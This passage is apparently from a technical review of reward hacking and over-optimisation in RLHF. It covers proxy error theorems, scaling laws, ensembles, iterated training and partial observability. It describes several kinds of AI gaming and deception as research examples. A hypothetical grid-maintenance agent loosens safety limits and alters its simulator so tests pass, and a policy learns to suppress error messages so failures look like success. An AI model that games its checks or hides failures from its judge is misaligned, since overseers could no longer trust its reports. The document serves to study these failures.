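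To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring sequences found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. But the chat model was so unlikely to write that sequence that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model, and would raise the average score by about 0.02.

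This is reasonable evidence that those two reward models aren't vulnerable in this way. It is weaker evidence about others, since the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences and future rewards may come from sources with heavier tails. Developers can also prevent the problem by capping the reward, and a rubric score with a fixed maximum is already capped. But when true utility is itself heavy-tailed, a cap can remove differences that matter. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would be penalised equally for a large loss and a ruinous one.

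### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit if the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit. But Gao and colleagues measured falls in the gold reward, a stronger model's score that they used in place of true utility. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that real errors depend on true utility, though they can't rule out heavy tails in the reward models that Gao and colleagues used.

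An example adapted from one of their footnotes shows the harm done when a proxy's error depends on true utility. Let true utility be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad answers (true utility above 1 or below −1). For answers in between, it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise has light tails and averages zero at every level of true utility, so the proxy seems fair.

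If the developers keep every answer that scores above 1, the average true utility of those answers is about 0.74. If they raise the threshold to 3, it drops to about 0.34, because truly excellent answers are so rare that ordinary answers with lucky errors outnumber them. At still higher thresholds, the average for these distributions slowly rises towards 1, although Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. Either limit is finite, whereas with independent errors of this kind the average would grow without bound.

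Stricter selection has made the results worse here, but the selected answers are still better than average. Training leaves users worse off than before only if it pushes true utility below its starting level.

### Leaving out part of what matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a model in which optimising a proxy can lower true utility even though the proxy contains no noise. True utility depends on several attributes of the world, and the proxy depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but every attribute uses up a shared resource, and each has a lowest possible value. The optimiser raises the proxy as far as the resource allows.

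If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the resource this frees to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy reward, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

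Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3, diversity and well-being start at 6, and no value can go below zero. The total is then 18. The optimiser may first bring all four to 5, which gives the highest possible total, 20. But the proxy can keep rising until it reaches its maximum, where revenue and engagement are each about 7.1, diversity and well-being are zero, and the total is 14.1, well below the initial 18.

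Their main theorem gives a condition under which the harm has no limit. The condition is that, for every level of true utility, the states that the resource allows and that reach at least that level form a compact set when the attributes' minimum values are ignored. Compact means roughly that moving far enough in any one direction leads out of the set. If the condition holds, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute pushes true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

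In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects to the condition because the theorem describes what would happen if an omitted attribute could fall far enough, and perhaps it can't. Suppose true utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, neither can be negative, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. The proxy is x alone, so optimisation ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. True utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 if x and y both start at 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if both start at 2, even though the compactness condition holds in both cases.

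The condition is also too strict. It fails for any true utility that has a lower bound, because every feasible state is then at least that good, and the set of feasible states is unbounded when the minimum values are ignored. For example, applying the sigmoid function to x + y confines it to values between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than others. Optimising for happiness alone is as harmful as before, but the theorem no longer covers this case.

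Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance**: in every state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. The best state for the proxy is then never the best state overall.
- **Actual Balance**: some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Optimising the proxy to the end then leaves things worse than doing nothing.

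In the example, Actual Balance holds when each starts at 3 but not when each starts at 2, which matches the outcome. Both conditions also depend less on how one measures utility. Actual Balance requires only that we can rank states from worse to better.

Actual Balance is useful in practice because people can judge whether it holds for a given task, although it arguably comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once we know that omitted attributes end at their minimum, the only remaining step is that this would be worse than today, which is the condition itself. For the screening report, the official could ask whether a report with no caveats, however clear and well referenced, would be worse than the reports the ministry gets now. If so, and if caveats compete for space with the things the score rewards, the developers should not optimise that score without limit.

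Neth stresses that these results are about the long run and don't show how soon true utility begins to decline. It may also never decline if the attributes don't compete. For example, a policy that learns to check its sources may write reports that are both better referenced and more accurate.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing the proxy over time can avoid the problem. Their method always includes in the proxy the attributes to which true utility is most and least sensitive, and keeps the others fixed. Neth replies that this requires measuring everything the designers used a proxy to avoid measuring. Stopping when true utility starts to fall requires less measurement, but someone must still notice the fall, and the effects may be delayed or have other causes.

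### Proxies that can never mislead

A natural response is to look for a proxy that is incomplete but safe. Skalse and colleagues define safety strictly. They call a proxy and a true reward unhackable if increasing the expected proxy reward can never reduce the expected true reward. The two are hackable if some policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another policy but a lower expected true reward.

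Some incomplete proxies pass this test when the choice of policies is limited. In one of their examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy can also safely ignore some differences in value between rooms. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the last room is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning the last one alone.

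Skalse and colleagues proved that some useful unhackable pair of rewards exists for any finite set of policies. But when the set includes all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random with any probabilities, a pair is unhackable only if the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant proxy is useless for training.

Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Small changes in a policy's probabilities can shift those frequencies in many directions. If the proxy and true utility are both sums of this kind, rank policies differently, and are not the same for every policy, some shift raises the proxy and lowers true utility.

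A proxy can rank every answer correctly and still give a higher reward to a policy with lower true utility. Suppose three answers have true utilities of 0, 1 and 3, and proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3. A policy that gives the worst and best answers half the time each averages 1.5 on both measures. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a higher proxy reward, 2, but a lower true utility, 1. Learned rewards are especially prone to this problem because a reward model fitted to judges' choices can get the order of answers right but the gaps in utility between them wrong.

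The same case shows why the theorem establishes only that harm is possible. If training maximises this proxy, the policy always gives the best answer, and true utility is as high as it can be. The theorem still holds among policies close to that optimum, but the disagreements there can be tiny. Compared with always giving the best answer, giving the middle answer 1% of the time lowers proxy reward by 0.01 and true utility by 0.02, while giving the worst answer 0.5% of the time lowers both by 0.015. The first of these policies has the higher proxy reward, but its true utility is 0.005 lower. A proxy and a true utility count as a hackable pair however small or large the loss is, and whether or not training ever moves from the better policy to the worse.

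Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and leave open when a hackable proxy is safe enough. To show how often reward hacking occurs, they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. This frequency depends on the proxies and the training method, so it can't be predicted from the theorem.

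A small error in a proxy can cause a large loss in true utility. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an environment with a final goal worth a large reward M and an instrumental goal that is useful only as a step towards it. The proxy gives the right reward everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives M/20. After reaching the final goal, the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If M is 100 and each round takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the final goal earns an average proxy reward of about 0.1 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5, so an agent that maximises the proxy stays there for ever. A judge who gives a little credit for useful preparation could create this kind of proxy without noticing.

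### Catastrophe from a fixed objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines objectives that depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it. It concludes that a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe if it pursues any such objective fixed in advance, unless the objective contains an impractical amount of information about what people want.

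They define a catastrophe as an expected result below some chosen threshold between two baselines. The first baseline is the best that a policy can do with no knowledge of the world or of people's wishes. A robot with random settings, for instance, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of skilfully maximising an objective unrelated to people's wishes. An agent that does this may rearrange the world into something nobody wants, which can be far worse than falling over.

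Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy that avoids catastrophe must satisfy

I ≥ (1 / p) · D(V ‖ v)

Here I is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. V is the safety threshold, and v is the average true reward from maximising an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that does so with probability v. Each outcome has an average chance, across the possible worlds, that a fully informed agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these averages.

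D is divided by p because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes the world will allow, so the proxy has to identify enough good outcomes that at least one is attainable. If V is 0.5 and v is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits. Each label in Stiennon and colleagues' dataset carries at most one bit, so the whole dataset supplies at most 64,832 bits, although the pretrained network supplies more.

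For a realistic coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. This estimate is much less certain than the theorem. In their simplified account, D is that large only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare, while 4 bits correspond to a safe share of about one in a thousand. Nobody has measured that share for a real task.

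The theorem also depends on four strong assumptions, and the conclusion changes as each is dropped.

The first version of the bound assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good doesn't help predict the reward of any other. Real preferences are correlated, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups, with equal rewards inside each group. The bound is then divided by p, the chance of reaching a group, and if a capable agent can nearly always reach some outcome in that group, dividing by p barely changes the bound. They expect grouping to help little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is plausible for narrow groups but less so for a broad one such as "the power stays on and nobody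 gets hurt".

The theorem also assumes that true reward is independent of what the agent can attain. Without this assumption, the theorem doesn't apply, and a less detailed proxy might be enough in a world where people have already made good outcomes easy to reach and bad ones hard.

The designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. They need to specify less at the start if they can watch the agent and correct the proxy, or if the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on these approaches but do not prove that they avert catastrophe.

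Finally, the agent knows its environment fully and maximises the proxy without restraint. When a KL penalty keeps the agent close to the uninformed policies, the result can be positive. Under a mild condition, for any limit on the number of bits in the proxy, some proxy and some level of optimisation together do better than the harmless baseline. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. The law doesn't give developers a way to find the right level, and limiting the agent also limits the good it can do.

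Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could forbid both tricks once they had thought of them, but the theorem concerns tricks they haven't thought of, and it applies only to an agent that searches for them. Developers often stop reinforcement learning early and deploy the policy with its parameters fixed, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a policy would keep searching.

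## How over-optimisation of reward models is measured

Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which proxy reward still rises while true utility falls. To find where it starts, researchers have to measure true utility repeatedly as the policy changes, and asking people each time costs too much. Most researchers therefore use a large reward model instead. They treat its score, called the gold reward, as true utility within the experiment, and they can compute it for millions of answers.

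### A model in place of the labellers

Gao and colleagues introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. A smaller policy wrote answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of these labels and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and recorded the gold reward as the policy moved away from its starting point.

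They measured the movement as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The gold reward followed a different curve for each method:

- **Best-of-n:** R(d) = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations. The coefficient α sets how fast the gain grows, and β sets how fast it shrinks. Both need a separate fit for each method and each proxy.

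The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. The gain at the peak is α²/4β. (α/2β is the distance at which the peak occurs, though a caption in the paper labels it as the peak reward.) If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, which takes about 147 answers per prompt to reach.

| Answers written (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
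| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

With these coefficients, the gain falls to zero at d = 4, but reaching that distance would take about 24 million answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger distances because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced. Its gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance.

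Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold reward well. Their formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. They chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, and its slope is infinite at the origin, so it can't be right for the first steps of training. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, the only one of the two rewards that developers normally see.

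Independent normal noise in the proxy can't explain why true utility falls in these curves, because under such noise expected true utility keeps rising with more optimisation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy starts to write answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

### What changes the curve

Larger proxies did better. For both methods, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the number of parameters grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size.

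More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes hardly beat guessing. New comparisons helped more than repeated passes over the same ones. Guessing gives an average penalty of 0.693 on held-out labels. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation when Gao and colleagues compared a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one. The larger policy gained less because it was better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. They had thought that a more capable policy might exploit the proxy sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

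Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their main experiments. When they added it, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at any given KL divergence but no higher gold reward. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping training early. This result challenges the common practice of using the penalty, though they warn that it may be sensitive to the training settings.

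KL divergence is also a poor scale for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

### How far more labels can help

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy.

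In their model, every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers admissible. They prove that no policy, however cleverly it uses the labels, can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof combines two separate limits, one of which comes from K. A policy that ignores the labels receives rewards that follow the original normal distribution. Raising the mean of that distribution by g requires a KL divergence of at least g²/(2σ²), so a policy whose KL divergence is at most K can gain at most σ√(2K).

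The limit from M arises because the labels cover few answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The labels give no information about other answers, so the expected reward of each stays at the average. At best, the policy picks the best of the compared answers, and the expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

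Aouad and colleagues also show that, when the budgets are large, developers can bring the gain within a factor of about √2 of the bound by taking √(2M) answers, comparing every pair and choosing the highest-ranked admissible one. Random errors in the labels don't change the form of the law.

The bound rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every answer is admissible (p = 1) and K is large enough not to matter, the gain from 300,000 comparisons is at most √(2 log 600,001), or about 5.16 standard deviations. With ten times as many comparisons, the bound is about 5.59, which is 8% higher.

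To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts that people had given chatbots, generated 600 answers to each, and had the gold model compare the answers in 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy for best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward it reached at any n.

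For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The √(log M) line accounted for at least 94.7% in all ten settings tested, including some where random noise had reversed about a third of the labels. A line in log M did nearly as well, at 99.0% for the smallest proxy. Statistical tests couldn't distinguish the two for that proxy, but favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies when the labels were clean.

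The choice between √(log M) and log M hardly matters for planning. Going from 300,000 to 3,000,000 comparisons would add about 30% as much as going from 600 to 300,000 did if √(log M) is right, and about 37% as much if log M is right.

The proof applies less well to real reward models than this fit suggests, because it assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent. The experiment contradicts that assumption. The test prompts and answers were all new, so none of the answers had been labelled. If rewards were independent, the proxies would have gained nothing on these prompts, yet they gained more with every increase in data. Gold rewards must depend on features that many answers share, such as relevance or correct arithmetic, which a reward model can learn from one set of answers and apply to another. The fraction p is meant to loosely represent this generalisation, but the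 experiment doesn't measure it.

The ceiling can disappear when answers share features. Suppose the gold reward is a weighted sum of 20 features that the proxy can detect. A few thousand comparisons might be enough to estimate the 20 weights, and the proxy would then rank all possible answers almost correctly, including those no one had compared. Only K would limit the gain. The figures of 5.16 and 5.59 are therefore properties of the model. The slow growth in the experiment is a separate, empirical finding, but it is confounded because Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts. We can't tell from the curve whether collecting more labels on the same prompts would produce the same growth.

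Their model also has no over-optimisation. Its proxy is the expected gold reward given the labels, so a policy's expected gold reward always equals its expected proxy reward. Raising K gives smaller and smaller gains but never a loss. Since Gao and colleagues did measure losses, their proxies cannot have been correct averages of this kind and must have given some unfamiliar answers higher scores than the labels justified.

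### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that over-optimisation also occurs with DPO, even though DPO trains the policy directly on preference labels. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each method they tried seven strengths of the KL penalty. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

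As the penalty weakened and the models moved further from their starting point, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the best results often came after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as Gao's reinforcement learning formula, so these results don't show which of the two formulas is right.

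The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it. Gao found that policy size made little difference but that larger reward models were more robust. These results may be compatible, because in DPO the policy is also the implicit reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the decline occurs because many different policies fit the labels equally well. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of answers that appear in the dataset. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the dataset contains one label preferring the first to the second and another preferring the second to the first. The loss is lowest when those two answers are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time achieves this, and so does one that almost always gives the third answer,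 which no judge has seen. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted probability onto sequences outside the data.

The usual training statistics did not predict the decline in win rate. With DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference labels had little or no correlation with the win rate. Correcting for summary length changed the curves but didn't remove the decline.

People, not GPT-4, produced the labels in this experiment, so some of the fall could reflect disagreement between them and GPT-4. The result is therefore a less clean measure of learning error than Gao's. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, nevertheless reports that over-optimisation persists across RLHF, DPO and selection among finished answers.

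### Distrusting uncertain scores

If a proxy gives unfamiliar answers unjustified scores, developers can lower the score where the reward model is uncertain, an approach called pessimism. An ordinary reward model outputs a single number with no measure of confidence. Developers can estimate its uncertainty by training an ensemble, a group of reward models with different starting points or training data, and measuring how much their scores differ.

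*UMM-RM*, a 2025 paper on merging reward models, lists the three usual ways to combine the scores: take their mean, take the lowest, or take the mean and subtract a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

r̃ = −β · log E[e^(−r/β)]

Here E is the average over the scores that are possible under the reward model, and β is now the strength of the KL penalty. r̃ is the mean score when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. In between, it is approximately the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance.

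For example, three reward models all give answer A a score of 2, but give answer B scores of 0, 3 and 6. B has the higher mean, 3 against 2. With a penalty strength of β = 10, B's adjusted score is about 2.7, still above A's 2, but with β = 1 it drops to about 1.05 and A ranks higher. The amount of pessimism that Hahami and colleagues recommend therefore follows from the penalty the developers have already chosen. A weak penalty lets the policy change more to get high scores, so those scores should be treated with more caution.

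Other methods estimate uncertainty differently. *From Curiosity to Caution*, a 2026 paper on best-of-n sampling, subtracts a multiple of an estimated uncertainty from each answer's score before picking the highest-scoring one. This works only if the estimate is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal representations in the reward model are far from those of the starting policy's answers. Like the KL penalty, both methods can penalise an answer for being unusually good.

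The evidence on how much pessimism helps is mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that discounting rewards on which either the ensemble or the human annotators disagree reduced incidents of reward hacking by 93.6%. But that figure comes from grid worlds, simple environments in which an agent moves between squares, and may not carry over to language. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that models trained more conservatively on fixed data may hack the reward more once online training begins. When the hacking comes from answers outside the reward model's training data, the paper finds that keeping a policy closer to its starting point does not make it safer later, contrary to the usual assumption.

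More fundamentally, disagreement within an ensemble reveals only errors that its members don't share. If every member has learned from the same labels that longer answers are better, all of them will give a padded answer a high score, and their agreement will make that score look reliable. Ensembles also take more compute to train or use than a single model.

### Collecting fresh labels

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers tackles the problem at its source, because those answers are no longer unfamiliar. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit. Suppose developers cover a total distance d in k equal rounds and train a new proxy before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

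k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the benefit of the extra rounds. It is about 0.69βd for two rounds, 1.10βd for three and 1.39βd for four, so each round adds less than the one before.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed each round, though most methods improved little after the third. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, the first-round policy's gold reward fell below zero, while that of later policies stayed above zero. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every method they tested.

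Training each new proxy on the labels from all rounds worked best. Averaging the proxies from different rounds gave no clear advantage over using the latest one, although combining them helped more when the proxies were larger. Restarting the policy from its original version in every round was safest. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it did not recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds.

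Gao's formula correctly predicted diminishing returns, but the returns probably diminished for other reasons. The formula assumes that each round continues from where the last one ended, which was the worst choice in these experiments. It also assumes that α and β don't change, but pooling the labels gives each proxy more data than the last.

### Stopping at the peak

Developers can also accept the proxy as it is and optimise it less. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that if true reward is bounded and depends only on the proxy score, the expected true reward in best-of-n sampling has at most one turning point as n grows. If it rises and then falls, it won't rise again, so a search for the best n can stop at the first peak.

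The peak depends on the proxy's errors. Suppose all answers are ranked by proxy score, and u is an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If true utility equals u for the bottom 95% of answers and is zero for the top 5%, the expected true utility of the highest-scoring of n random answers is n/(n + 1) · 0.95^(n + 1). This is 0.45 for n = 1, peaks at 0.62 for n = 4, and falls to 0.32 for n = 20. Choosing the best of 20 with a proxy that is right about 95% of answers can therefore give lower expected true utility than choosing an answer at random.

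Khalaf and colleagues use this idea in HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best n using a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards. It can also tune soft best-of-n sampling, which picks among the n answers at random but favours higher scores. In experiments with a separate gold model and small proxies, a well-chosen setting reached the peak gold reward and avoided the decline that follows. In some runs the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, and ignoring the proxy worked best.

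The need for true rewards is a serious limitation, because developers use a proxy when they lack them. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating with a stronger reward model or a language-model judge instead, but this finds the peak of the substitute's score, which may not be the peak of true reward. The proxy's own results do not help with calibration. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that best-of-n sampling beats the starting policy on the proxy in n/(n + 1) of cases, while its shortfall in true reward can grow in proportion to √n.

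Soft selection had less favourable results in one test outside language. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies it to models that turn images and instructions into actions, with 75 candidates per choice. No single setting gave both the most tasks completed safely and the fewest episodes with a safety violation under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

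### What the gold model misses as well

One of Gao's test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes that let water in and damage passing vehicles, with a gold reward of 0.55. The pothole answer counts as an improvement in the experiment, although most people would say "A sponge" was the right answer.

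The gold model is itself a learned proxy for human judgement, and in Gao's study it had the same GPT-3 architecture as the models trained to imitate it. The curves don't reveal mistakes that the gold model shares with those models. Gao and colleagues note that correlation between reward models may keep their results from carrying over to real settings. They also say that their design leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people want.

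That second omission would remain even with a perfect gold model, because the gold model scores the same text as the proxy. Its score is a function m(v) of the view v, so the curves show how the average of m(v) changes with the policy, but not whether the facts behind the view have changed. For example, the screening report based on a flawed trial would get the same gold and proxy rewards as an identical-looking report based on a sound one. A larger proxy, more labels, an ensemble or a better stopping point would bring the proxy closer to m(v), but the two reports would still get the same reward. Measuring that error requires a gold scorer with access to information the labeller couldn't see, such as the trial's patient records.

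## Facts the judge cannot see

A judge may understand a screening report and still not know that the trial behind it was flawed. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches a policy in this situation, which they call partial observability. In their model, the judge compares an AI agent's whole courses of action but sees only part of each, as when a user rates a chatbot's answer without seeing the web pages it drew on.

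### Scoring what seems to have happened

We first assume that the judge sees everything. The true return G(τ) of a trajectory τ represents true utility here. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, unlimited comparisons reveal the difference in return between any two trajectories. The labels therefore determine G up to an additive constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

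Now suppose the judge sees only an observation O(τ), such as a log file. The judge has a belief B, which gives a probability to each trajectory that might lie behind the observation, and scores the expected return under that belief:

G_obs(τ) = Σ_τ′ B(τ′ | O(τ)) · G(τ′)

Standard RLHF treats the labels as though the judge had seen τ itself, so with enough data the reward model learns G_obs instead of G. Training then raises J_obs, the average of G_obs over the policy's trajectories, but the developers wanted to raise J, the average of G. Training therefore maximises how good the work looks to someone with this judge's view and beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that the same happens with DPO, because it fits the same labels.

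The judge in this model is better than most real judges because they calculate expected values correctly from their beliefs. Apart from the facts they cannot see, their only fault is the random noise in the Bradley-Terry formula. The model also leaves out what happens after the work is finished, a separate problem that *RLHS* (2025) addresses.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The judge can overrate a trajectory or underrate it. Lang and colleagues define the two errors as

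E⁺(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ)) and E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ))

and average each over the trajectories that a policy produces. They then compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference, and a higher J_obs.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, and a lower J.

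Overjustification can do harm even though it leaves the judge better informed. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser. Spending fifteen minutes on last week's work would leave time to plan the next steps. A student who spends the whole hour proving how much they did gives the adviser a more accurate picture but leaves no time for planning.

Their main theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation, and that training finds a policy that maximizes J_obs. If this policy is not truly best, and a truly best policy does not also maximize J_obs, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with that best policy.

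The proof uses the fact that E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G for any single trajectory. For any policy, the average overestimation minus the average underestimation therefore equals J_obs − J. The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so this difference is larger for the trained policy. It must therefore have more overestimation than the best policy, or less underestimation. More overestimation with a higher J_obs meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower J meets the definition of overjustification.

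The theorem therefore classifies failures but doesn't predict how often they occur or how bad they are. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) express the same idea as an inequality in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. If a policy is truly 2 points worse than the best one, training can prefer it only if the judge's error favours it over the best one by at least 2 points.

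"Deceptive" also has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. A policy can meet the definition without intending to mislead, or even representing the judge, if training has reinforced whatever looked good. Overrating is also not always harmful. In one of Lang's examples, the judge overrates the chosen action, but it is still the best one available.

### How the judge reads a silent log

Whether training rewards concealment depends on how the judge interprets missing information. In Lang's main example, an agent must install Nvidia drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The judge sees only a log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, installing CUDA earns another 10, and a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The agent can add a command that discards error messages, so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. The judge dislikes this, and a hidden failure loses a further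 r points.

If the log records the drivers and nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a return of −4 − r. Let h be the probability that the judge gives to a hidden failure. The judge then scores the silent log at

(1 − h) · 1 + h · (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

A failure that shows in the log scores −4. Hiding errors therefore earns more than showing them whenever

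h < 5 / (5 + r)

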